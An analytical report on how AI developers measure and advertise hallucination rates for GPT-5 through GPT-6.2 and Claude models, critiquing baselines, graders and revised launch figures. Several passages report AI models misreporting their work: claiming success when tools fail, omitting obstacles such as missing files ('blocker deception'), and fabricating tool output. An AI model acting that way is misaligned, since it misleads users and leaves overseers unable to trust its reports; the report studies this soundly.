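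The researchers also examined 200 HaluEval errors by hand and traced most of them to incorrect reasoning steps. They suggested that reinforcement learning encourages such steps when it rewards only the final answer. This is plausible, but classifying errors cannot establish what caused them. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), concluded that evidence was growing that reasoning models hallucinate more, but that researchers still disagreed about models with complete post-training, which include the commercial models most people use.

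Newer reasoning models have since made fewer errors than o3, which shows that reasoning training need not raise error rates. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. On SimpleQA without web access, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. The o3 figures differ from those in the April card, perhaps because OpenAI compares new models with the latest versions of old ones. The gap in errors was proportionally wider in long answers. Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores* lists hallucination rates of 0.7% to 1.0% for GPT-5 on three sets of prompts, compared with 4.5% to 5.7% for o3.

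gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini, mainly because it abstained more often. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT.

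## GPT-5 to GPT-5.6: error rates on real conversations and the claims made from them

PersonQA and SimpleQA, the two tests in the o3 card, consist of short questions meant to make a model fail, so they are a poor measure of errors in everyday use. For GPT-5, which replaced o3 in ChatGPT in August 2025, OpenAI added a test based on users' real conversations.

GPT-5 is several models in one product. A fast model called gpt-5-main answers most questions, a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking takes the harder ones, and a program called a router chooses between them. In the system card, OpenAI compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking with o3.

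### Grading ordinary conversations

OpenAI had each model answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search on. A grading model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each response, checked them, and marked errors as major or minor. The claim-level error rate counts both kinds, while the response-level rate counts only major errors.

Human reviewers agreed with this grader 75% of the time, but they judged only claims it had already extracted, so their check could not reveal false claims it had missed. OpenAI's description of the test also leaves out the number of conversations and what counts as a major error.

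The table gives the results from OpenAI's chart.

| Search on | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 9.6% | 12.9% | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| Responses with a major error | 11.6% | 20.6% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| Correct claims per response | 5.9 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |

The last row matters because a model can lower its response-level error rate by making fewer claims. gpt-5-main made about 6.5 claims per response, counting both right and wrong ones, and GPT-4o made about 7.8. That is 16% fewer claims, and the share that were wrong was 26% lower. Together, these changes cut the average number of false claims per response from about 1.0 to 0.6. The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking also made fewer claims than o3, but most of its improvement came from greater accuracy.

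### The 45% and 80% claims

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), published the same day as the card, reported that GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's and, with thinking, about 80% less likely to contain one than o3's. These figures are the card's response-level reductions of 44% and 78%, rounded up. The post correctly identified the older models, the type of prompt and the use of search. The claim-level results would have given smaller reductions of 26% and 65%.

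Among the reasoning models, about 220 of every 1,000 o3 responses contained a major error, compared with 48 of every 1,000 from gpt-5-thinking. This change can be reported as a fall of 17.2 percentage points, a 78% relative reduction in responses with a major error, or a 22% relative increase in responses without one (from 78.0% to 95.2%). All three figures are accurate, but the 78% alone doesn't show how common errors were, because a fall from 22 responses per 1,000 to about 5 would also be a 78% reduction.

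The launch post gave no absolute rates for factual errors, so its readers could not tell that more than one in nine responses from gpt-5-main, the model that answers most questions, still contained a major error. The post did give absolute rates for deception, meaning responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. These rates fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

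The post also left out the word "major", which turned the claim into one about all factual errors. The card does not give the share of responses with any error, but the averages above allow a rough range. With about 0.6 false claims per response, between 11.6% and 63% of gpt-5-main's responses contained at least one error. For GPT-4o, the range is 20.6% to 100%. The reduction in responses with any factual error could therefore have been much larger or smaller than 45%.

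### The effect of search

OpenAI reported GPT-5's results on ordinary conversations only with search on. To compare performance with and without search, it used two public sets of prompts: LongFact, on broad concepts or specific objects such as people and places, and FActScore, on the lives of notable people. OpenAI used o3 to list the claims in each response, check them in batches of ten with its browsing tool, and mark each one true, false or unsure.

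The table shows the percentage of claims that were wrong with browsing enabled and disabled, taken from OpenAI's charts. The bars are assumed to follow the order of the legends. OpenAI did not chart gpt-5-main or GPT-4o with search.

| Prompts | Search | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | o4-mini | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | On | 0.7% | 4.5% | 3.1% | | |
| | Off | 1.1% | 5.9% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
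| LongFact, objects | On | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.1% | | |
| | Off | 1.4% | 7.9% | 9.6% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| FActScore | On | 1.0% | 5.7% | 5.1% | | |
| | Off | 3.7% | 24.2% | 37.7% | 6.9% | 5.6% |

Search helped most with biographies, which are full of dates, places and job titles. It cut o4-mini's error rate on them from 37.7% to 5.1%, slightly below the larger o3's. Search made less difference on broad concepts, which a model is more likely to have learned in training, and o4-mini did slightly worse on these with search.

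At launch, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 with thinking hallucinated about six times less than o3 on these prompts, and called this "a clear leap forward" for long answers. The ratio is about right, but o3 was a weak baseline. In the chart without search, the older GPT-4o had a slightly lower error rate than gpt-5-thinking on both kinds of LongFact prompt, and a lower rate than its successor, gpt-5-main, on biographies. GPT-4o may have made safer claims, since these rates do not measure how much a response covers. The choice of baseline mattered much less on ordinary conversations, where GPT-4o and o3 had similar error rates.

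Improvements were also modest on SimpleQA without search. GPT-4o answered 52% of the questions wrongly and gpt-5-main 47%, a relative reduction of about 10%. For the reasoning models, the reduction was 13%. Both are much smaller than the 44% and 78% reductions on ordinary conversations, so a customer could not assume that GPT-5's recall of obscure facts had improved as much.

An outside test found a similar dependence on search. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* describes how a researcher named Asai examined the citations GPT-5 produced for literature reviews. Without internet access, the model fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39% wrong.

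In a separate test of what models do when search fails, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, then asked questions that required it. It classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks, including ones with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Kalai and colleagues recommend this kind of reward, but OpenAI did not test its effect separately from the rest of the training. On AbstentionBench, a test with many unanswerable or poorly specified questions, gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, modestly better than o3's 44%.

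### GPT-5.2: slightly better or 30% better

In December 2025, OpenAI repeated the conversation test for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a later reasoning model in the series. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the model performed "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. The rates are in charts, which Aigazine transcribed as follows.

| Search on | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
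|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 cut false claims by 47% and responses with a major error by 34% compared with GPT-5.1. The reductions were smaller compared with GPT-5, at 27% and 21%, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Half of the fall in responses with a major error, from 8.8% to 5.8%, reversed the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

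These figures are not comparable with those from August. In the original GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong, four times the December figure for GPT-5 Thinking. Yet only 4.8% of its responses had a major error in August, compared with 7.3% in December. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or how the grader divides responses into claims. Splitting the same text into more claims could lower the claim-level rate, but that alone would not explain why more responses had major errors. OpenAI says that its use of the latest versions of older models should change their results only slightly. Readers can compare models within one card, but comparing August's 4.5% with December's 0.8% would greatly exaggerate the progress.

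In the launch post for GPT-5.2, OpenAI backed its claim of a 30% reduction with absolute figures in an appendix. With search, the share of ChatGPT answers with errors fell from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 to 6.1%. Without search, it fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative reduction of about 6%. The 30% claim therefore depends on search. OpenAI disclosed this in a note under the claim, and added that it had used the maximum reasoning effort and that the models checking the answers could make mistakes.

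The launch post's figure of 8.8% for GPT-5.1 matches the card's rate of responses with a major error. *GPT‑5.2*, by the blogger stephenvantran (2025), quotes Mashable's report that OpenAI's documentation gave hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, apparently without search. The GPT-5.1 figure here also matches the one in the launch post. So the post's "answers without errors" probably means answers without major errors, and the share with any error would be higher than 6.1%. The two sources differ slightly for GPT-5.2, perhaps because OpenAI used different settings.

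In the same data, the effect of search differed between models. GPT-5.1 made fewer errors than GPT-5 without search but more with it. Its memory may have improved while its handling of web sources got worse, though chance or a change in how much each model wrote could also have contributed.

OpenAI also used a language model to sort the prompts by topic and looked separately at five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. It found that GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five. This is presumably the percentage of claims that were wrong, not the percentage of responses containing an error, since the latter was several times higher for all topics combined.

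At rates this low, the grader's mistakes matter more. If it wrongly flagged one correct claim in every 200, that would add about 0.5 percentage points to the error rate, more than half of the measured 0.8%. False claims that it missed would lower the measured rate. OpenAI reported no new comparison with human graders alongside the GPT-5.2 results, so it is unclear how close the true rate is to 0.8%.

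### GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6: relative claims

The next model in this line was GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* called it the company's "most factual model yet". Its individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI measured both reductions on prompts for which users had flagged factual errors, not on a representative sample of conversations.

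The post gave no absolute rates, but the difference between the two percentages may indicate how high they were. Suppose every response has ten claims and errors are independent. If the claim-level error rate falls by a third, from 1.5% to 1%, the share of responses with an error falls by almost as much, from 14% to 9.6%. If the claim-level rate falls from 15% to 10%, the share falls from 80% to 65%, a drop of only 19%. The second case resembles OpenAI's result, so errors may have remained common on these difficult prompts. Alternatively, GPT-5.4 may have made more claims per response. On a health test, its answers averaged 24% longer than GPT-5.2's.

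OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) offers little support for the accuracy claim. Its baseline safety evaluations, where OpenAI had reported hallucinations for GPT-5.2, include no hallucination test. They do include a new check on representative conversations. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 rewrite the final reply in recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, then automatically labeled the new replies for unsafe content and deception. From these labels it estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. OpenAI could have used the same conversations to estimate an absolute rate of factual errors, although checking facts takes more work than recognizing harassment.

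OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that the hallucination test in the model's system card used real conversations that users had flagged. According to the newsletter writer karozieminski, OpenAI's results showed that GPT-5.5's individual claims were right more often than an earlier model's. A model can improve in this way and still often guess on hard questions instead of declining to answer.

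In May 2026, ChatGPT's default became GPT-5.5 Instant, a separate model built for quick replies. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* reports 52.5% fewer erroneous claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer on user-flagged conversations. Both figures come from internal evaluations and count claims, whereas the GPT-5 launch post counted responses.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.3 Instant, the model's direct predecessor, as the main model for comparison and notes that there was no GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI's accuracy claims for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant are about separate lines of models, so multiplying the reductions in errors together would not give the progress of either line.

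GPT-5.6 followed in July as three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra and the fast Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry rather than factual accuracy. A result from one model would be a poor guide to the other two, because smaller models tend to know less, as the results for o4-mini showed.

### How under 1% and 86% can both be correct

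OpenAI's best-known low error rate, below 1%, is for GPT-5.2 with search. According to karozieminski, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis. These figures are for different models, but a single model could have both rates.

Suppose answering users' questions requires 1,000 facts, and a model gets 990 of them right, from memory or by looking them up. It invents answers for 86% of the other ten and declines to answer the rest. About nine of its nearly 1,000 claims are then false, a claim-level error rate of 0.9%. Its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula is still 86%, because the formula covers only the ten facts the model did not get right.

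Such failures are also much more common on the benchmark, because its questions are hard and the model cannot search. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, which karozieminski describes as the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions, and answered partially or abstained on the other 6%.

GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 37% of the questions, compared with 49% for GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was higher than GPT-5's 81%. It answered more questions correctly, so it had fewer occasions to guess, but it guessed on a larger share of them. Both numbers are useful to someone choosing a model for obscure questions, because the share of wrong answers indicates how often the model will mislead and the hallucination rate indicates how likely it is to guess without warning when it lacks the answer.

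The test's score may overstate how often users are misled, because they can see a hedge or answer a request for clarification. As on SimpleQA, a wrong answer counts as wrong even if the model hedges. A request for clarification does not count as correct either, even though it might be the most useful reply to an ambiguous question.

Neither figure applies to everyone. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that many requests from developers' own software do not use browsing. A company that uses GPT-5.5 without search to answer questions about obscure regulations should expect results closer to those on AA-Omniscience than to those in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

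## GPT-6 Astra: a relative measure in the system card and revised figures at launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, on September 3, 2026. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the company had estimated how often ChatGPT's answers to ordinary questions contained errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead compares Astra with Sol on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. This comparison shows that Astra makes fewer errors than Sol on difficult cases, but not how often it errs in everyday use. The launch post included a percentage for hallucinations, but OpenAI changed the figure twice in about a day, and it probably measures something other than factual errors.

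### One test and two measures

The card's section on hallucinations contains one test. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, removed identifying details, and had newer models answer them again. It measured how many of the new answers contained any factual error (we call this the any-error rate) and how many repeated the error the user had flagged (the repeat rate).

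Suppose a user asked about a museum and flagged the opening year in the reply as wrong. If a new model gives the right year but names the wrong architect, its answer counts toward the any-error rate but not the repeat rate. The any-error rate can't be lower than the repeat rate because it includes repeated errors. The difference between them is how often a model avoids the flagged error but makes a different one.

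OpenAI put the results in a chart and says in the text only that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than Sol and is "significantly less likely" to repeat the flagged ones. The improvement was largest at settings where the model answers quickly, with little reasoning. These settings may have had the most room for improvement, since the model has less chance to catch its mistakes.

OpenAI warns readers not to treat error rates on these conversations as production rates, which should be much lower. The any-error rate also differs from the response-level rates in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cards, which counted only major errors, so the Astra chart can't be used to extend the earlier series.

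### The move away from representative conversations

Between December 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI appears to have changed how it measures factual accuracy. It tested GPT-5.2 on prompts that imitate ordinary ChatGPT use (thousands of them, according to Aigazine). By the launch of GPT-5.4 in March, it was basing its accuracy claims on flagged conversations.

OpenAI says in the Astra card that it uses flagged conversations because they capture cases especially prone to hallucination. This explains why it added such a test, but not why it stopped publishing a rate for representative conversations. A likely explanation appears in the card's section on harmful requests, where OpenAI says it adopted harder examples because models had nearly reached the maximum score on its older tests.

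The same may have happened with factual errors. If an old model errs in 1% of conversations and a new one in 0.5%, a test of 1,000 conversations will find about ten errors from the old model and five from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the test uses harder conversations, where the rates are 40% and 20%, it will find about 400 and 200. Developers therefore have good reason to prefer the harder test when they want to know whether a model has improved and where it still fails, but customers who want to know how often an answer will be wrong need the easier one.

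OpenAI has ways to study ordinary use. It simulated Astra's behavior on more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, to forecast how often the model would overstep its instructions. It published no similar estimate for factual errors.

Two later OpenAI documents did not restore a production rate. The October update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, still report hallucination tests only on flagged cases.

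Factual accuracy has also become less prominent in OpenAI's safety reporting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important things to know about the safety of Astra's launch, and none concerns factual errors. Most deal with cyberattacks, attempts to misuse the model, and the model's own unauthorized actions. These risks are arguably more serious than a factual error such as a wrong date, but most users are far more likely to encounter a factual error.

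### What flagged conversations can and cannot reveal

The flagged set, which consists of questions people really asked, is a good test of known weaknesses. The repeat rate works like a regression test in software, in which engineers check that each new version has not brought back old bugs. Without such a test, a developer could easily release a model that repeats mistakes its users had already reported.

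However, people can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who works at the museum will spot the wrong opening year, but someone who asked because they didn't know will probably believe it. The set therefore contains too few of the most convincing errors, and a model could improve greatly on the mistakes users catch without improving on those they miss.

Users can also flag true statements as errors. If a new model repeats one, a careless grader would count the correct answer as a repeated error. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it verified the flags.

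Nor can either measure distinguish a model that knows more from one that writes shorter answers or abstains more often.

It is also unclear whether Astra was trained on these conversations or similar ones. OpenAI states that it built several of its tests of unauthorized behavior after it had finished training the model, so the model could not have been trained on them, but the hallucination section contains no such statement. If OpenAI used flagged conversations in training, a low repeat rate would show that it had corrected known mistakes, but would be weaker evidence about how often the model makes new ones.

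### Why the test can favor a newer model

Rerunning both models on the flagged conversations removes the bias from errors the old model made by chance the first time, but the bias from that model's particular weaknesses remains.

Imagine two models that are equally accurate. Each gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and always the same 100, but only 40 questions defeat both. The result of a comparison then depends on who chose the questions:

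| Questions in the test | Old model wrong | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| The 100 that the old model gets wrong | 100% | 40% |
| The 100 that the new model gets wrong | 40% | 100% |

The new model appears to make 60% fewer errors when tested on cases the old model failed, although neither model is better overall. If the test were built from the new model's failures, the old model would appear to make fewer errors.

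How much this affects the comparison between Astra and Sol depends on which models made the flagged errors, and OpenAI identifies those models only as "prior models". If Sol made most of the errors, the test favors Astra. If they came from GPT-5.5 and older models, the comparison is fairer, because neither Astra nor Sol made the errors used to select the conversations. Even then, Sol might share more of the older models' weaknesses than Astra does.

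OpenAI recognizes this effect elsewhere in the card. It used attacks developed against earlier models to measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It notes that those models' lower scores are therefore "expected" and do not represent their performance in real use. In the hallucination section, OpenAI cautions readers about the absolute rates but not about the comparison. Testing both models on a random sample of conversations would avoid the problem, and adding conversations that users flag after Astra's release would reduce it.

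### The figures that changed at launch

A table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for an "internal hallucination benchmark". The Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies of the post to show how these results changed. Times are US Eastern, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Version of the post | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
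|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 4.7 |
| September 4, when Fortune's article appeared | 4.2% | 12.2% | 2.9 |

OpenAI put the post online shortly after 2 p.m. and then withdrew it. It first told Fortune that a bug in its publishing system was responsible, then that there had been an internet outage. Later it said that it could not disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures. When the post became widely visible later that afternoon, it showed the lower rates.

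An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made "fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. This is a general explanation for all the revisions, without identifying what OpenAI changed in the hallucination test or why it changed the figures back.

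A drop of 2.2 points counts as a few percentage points, but it halved Astra's rate and raised its apparent advantage over Sol from about three times to almost five. Such ratios are unstable when error rates are low. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts and then returned exactly to their earlier values, so OpenAI probably switched between two sets of results obtained under different conditions. Random variation within a single setup is a less likely explanation.

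Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items. With 200 items, a rate of 4.2% would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points, so chance could plausibly explain a result of 2% on another sample of that size. With 2,000 items, the margin would be about 0.9 points, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation.

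Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. Some other revisions fit that suspicion. On a difficult mathematics test, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, which made Astra's lead look larger. The score had risen to 83% by the time of Forlini's article, and a later version of OpenAI's post shows the original 87.8% again. But other revisions helped Anthropic, such as Fable 5.1's rise from 56.6% to 58.1% on a health test. OpenAI also went back to the less flattering hallucination figures. Together, the revisions look more like hurried preparation than a consistent effort to favor Astra, although they don't rule out some selective reporting.

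Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that he was not surprised, because the model and the test setup often change in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revise a score. The hallucination figures have no footnote, although OpenAI has given such explanations in other cases. A footnote in the launch post explains why Sol scored 5.5% on one cybersecurity test but 11.5% with a looser limit on turns, and the system card's change log records the correction to Astra's health results.

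### What the 4.2% probably measures

The 4.2% "hallucination rate" in OpenAI's launch post appears to measure how often Astra misrepresents its capabilities and the actions available to it, though many readers would take it as the share of answers that contain a false statement about the world. OpenAI placed the figure in a table on alignment, alongside tests of whether the model circumvents restrictions. OpenAI writes in the accompanying text that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent these in a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which matches the ratio between the two models' rates, 12.2% and 4.2%.

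The figure would also be surprisingly low if it came from the flagged conversations in the system card. OpenAI expects much higher error rates on those than in ordinary use, and even on ordinary prompts, 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses had a major error. Astra could have improved enough to explain the low figure, but the launch post and the card's hallucination section more likely report different tests.

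If so, the 4.2% counts statements such as a promise to send an email when the model has no access to email. Such statements matter to anyone who delegates work to a model, but their rate is weak evidence of how often it gets a date or a drug dose wrong. The label "internal hallucination benchmark" is then misleading, particularly because the card's "Hallucinations" section covers factual errors. The launch post would also have given no rate for factual errors in ordinary answers, although the GPT-5.2 post had given one nine months earlier.

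Whatever the figure measures, users may get worse results than it suggests. In a note to the post, OpenAI says that scores are "the maximum at any effort", which for an error rate presumably means the best result at any level of reasoning. OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its service for developers, and acknowledges that output in ChatGPT may differ slightly.

### An outside measurement

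Astra also did much better than Sol on AA-Omniscience, an independent closed-book test. Keenable's *GPT-6 Astra is elite at agents, math and cyber*, an online comparison of published results, reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. When Sol lacked the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, while Astra did so about half the time and otherwise abstained or gave a partly correct answer.

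The effect on the total number of errors depends on how many questions each model answered correctly. If both had answered 57% correctly, as GPT-5.5 did, Sol would have given wrong answers to about 40% of all questions and Astra to about 22%. This 45% reduction would come entirely from guessing less.

This evidence supports OpenAI's claim that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than Sol. It largely avoids the bias of the flagged conversations, because Artificial Analysis did not choose its questions from complaints about OpenAI's models. But like those conversations, the test is a poor guide to everyday use, in this case because the model cannot search the web.

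OpenAI's launch tables include Artificial Analysis's scores for general intelligence and coding, but not its AA-Omniscience result. On the general index, OpenAI lists nearly equal scores, 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. AA-Omniscience would have been much better evidence of progress, but it would also have put a hallucination rate of 51% in the same post as one of 4.2%, and OpenAI would have had to explain how both could be true.

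### GPT-6.2 Astra: factual errors

OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and released a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, with it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with better results on demanding professional tasks at lower cost. The system card's highlights don't concern factual errors either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), lists seven, including the models' skill at cyberattacks, their awareness of being tested and OpenAI's defenses against copying.

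One news report, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), suggests that the new models are less accurate. The Chinese technology outlet, known in English as GeekPark, published it within hours of the release. According to its summary, developers experienced unstable behavior, poor communication and a rising hallucination rate. The article opens with an American entrepreneur who called the model basically unusable eight minutes after its launch. Early complaints like this can alert testers to a problem, but they are not enough to establish an error rate, and they tend to come from people whose first attempts went badly.

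### GPT-6.2 Astra: unreported obstacles

OpenAI was more forthcoming about another problem, "blocker deception", in which a model runs into an obstacle and leaves it out of its report. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on it. In its launch post, OpenAI disclosed that the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. It added that instructions built into Codex substantially reduce these omissions. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also listed the finding among the card's highlights, and the models otherwise performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests.

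Press coverage also reported the result as a ratio without a base rate. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) repeats a report by The New Stack, a technology news site, that GPT-6.2 Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, and points out that the headline does not identify the model used for comparison.

A model can omit information in this way without making a factual error. Suppose a company asks a model to summarize sales in five regions, but the file for one region is missing. If the model accurately summarizes the other four and never mentions the gap, every sentence may be true, but the reader will draw a false conclusion about the company. A model might also report every missing file and still misstate the year the company was founded. More knowledge or better search would help with the year but not with the omission. The November result is therefore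 no evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra gets more facts wrong.

Progress in candor can reverse. GPT-6 Astra had done much better than Sol on related tests. In one, OpenAI asked the models a question that would normally require a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as Astra. Sol also misreported its work four times as often in coding tasks chosen to tempt models into doing so.

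The search test also shows how factual errors can be more harmful when a model doesn't report an obstacle. A model that cannot search may answer from memory, where its error rate is higher, and the user will assume it has looked the answer up. If the model mentions the failed search, the answer is no more accurate, but the user knows to check it.

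## Anthropic's Claude system cards: right, wrong and unsure reported separately

Since March 2026, OpenAI has described its models' factual accuracy mainly by comparing them with one another. Anthropic's system cards for Claude instead give absolute results on hard questions, with separate figures for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Two of the models Anthropic released in 2026 answered more questions correctly than the models it compared them with, but also abstained less and gave more wrong answers, a trade-off that accuracy alone would not show. Like SimpleQA, however, these tests are a poor guide to how often a model errs in everyday use.

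### Closed-book questions

The broadest set of tests is in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the model three closed-book benchmarks in English: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult human-written questions. It graded each response as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and calculated a net score by subtracting the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones.

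It also used ECLeKTic, a Google benchmark in 12 languages. Each question comes from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of those languages when Google built the test. Google then translated the question into the other 11. To answer a question in Korean about a village described only in the Portuguese Wikipedia, a model has to use in Korean what it learned in Portuguese. Anthropic's previous card had used only the original-language questions, which are easier.

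*Honesty & Hallucinations* transcribes the results from charts. The wrong-answer figures for 100Q-Hard, the right-answer figures for ECLeKTic, and the last two rows are calculated from that transcription.

| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60.1% | 32.7% |
| Wrong | 27.0% | 12.1% |
| Unsure | 12.9% | 55.2% |
| Net score | 33.1 | 20.6 |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 68% | 18% |

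The model was much more cautious on ECLeKTic, the multilingual test. When it did not answer correctly there, it usually said it was unsure, whereas on the English questions it usually gave a wrong answer.

Mythos Preview also answered about 70% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified and 71% on AA-Omniscience. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, answered only 41% correctly on 100Q-Hard.

Anthropic takes the high net scores as a sign that Mythos Preview is better calibrated than earlier models. It may be, but a model can also raise its net score by learning more. A model that knows 40 of 100 answers, guesses wrongly on 30 questions and abstains on 30 has a net score of 10. If it learns 20 more answers and still guesses wrongly on half of the questions it can't answer, it will have 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 abstentions, which raises its net score to 40 even though it is no better at recognizing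 what it doesn't know.

### False premises and missing files

Some questions have no right answer because they assume something false. To test how models handle such questions, Anthropic invented concepts, theories and research. It asked a direct question about whether each one exists and an indirect question that assumed it does, such as how people typically apply it. If a model denied that the thing existed but then explained how to apply it, Anthropic counted the pair of answers as dishonest, because the model had gone along with a premise it could recognize as false.

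Mythos Preview passed 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6 and 57% for the small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder because models were scoring near the maximum on the previous version. As Anthropic describes it, the test measures consistency more than factual accuracy. A model that treated the invented theory as real both times would make two factual errors without being inconsistent.

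Another benchmark, MASK, tests whether a model will contradict its stated belief under pressure from a user or a developer's instructions. Mythos Preview stayed honest in 95.4% of cases, the same as two older Claude models.

To test for input hallucinations, Anthropic wrote two sets of 500 prompts. One set required a tool the model didn't have, such as one for running code or querying a database. The other left out something essential, such as an attachment, or referred to a conversation that had never happened. A model passed if it pointed out what was missing. Earlier Claude models often made up tool output in the format a real tool would have used. Mythos Preview usually replied that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

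It still failed on 15.2% of the missing-tool prompts and 6.2% of the others. Opus 4.6 failed on 74% of the missing-tool prompts, but Anthropic warns that this figure is inflated because the company selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. The same bias may affect OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, though Anthropic's warning is clearer. Haiku 4.5, which failed on 38%, is a fairer comparison.

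### More right answers and more wrong ones

In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Its *System Card* (2026) reports a net score of 0.49 on the public part of AA-Omniscience, equivalent to 49 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, and its rate of wrong answers was 6% higher.

If those are percentage points, as seems likely, Opus 5 attempted about 17 more questions in every 100, giving 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones. Its extra attempts were more successful than o3's extra attempts on PersonQA, which produced more wrong answers than right ones. For questions like these, Opus 5 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good; otherwise, Opus 4.8 is better.

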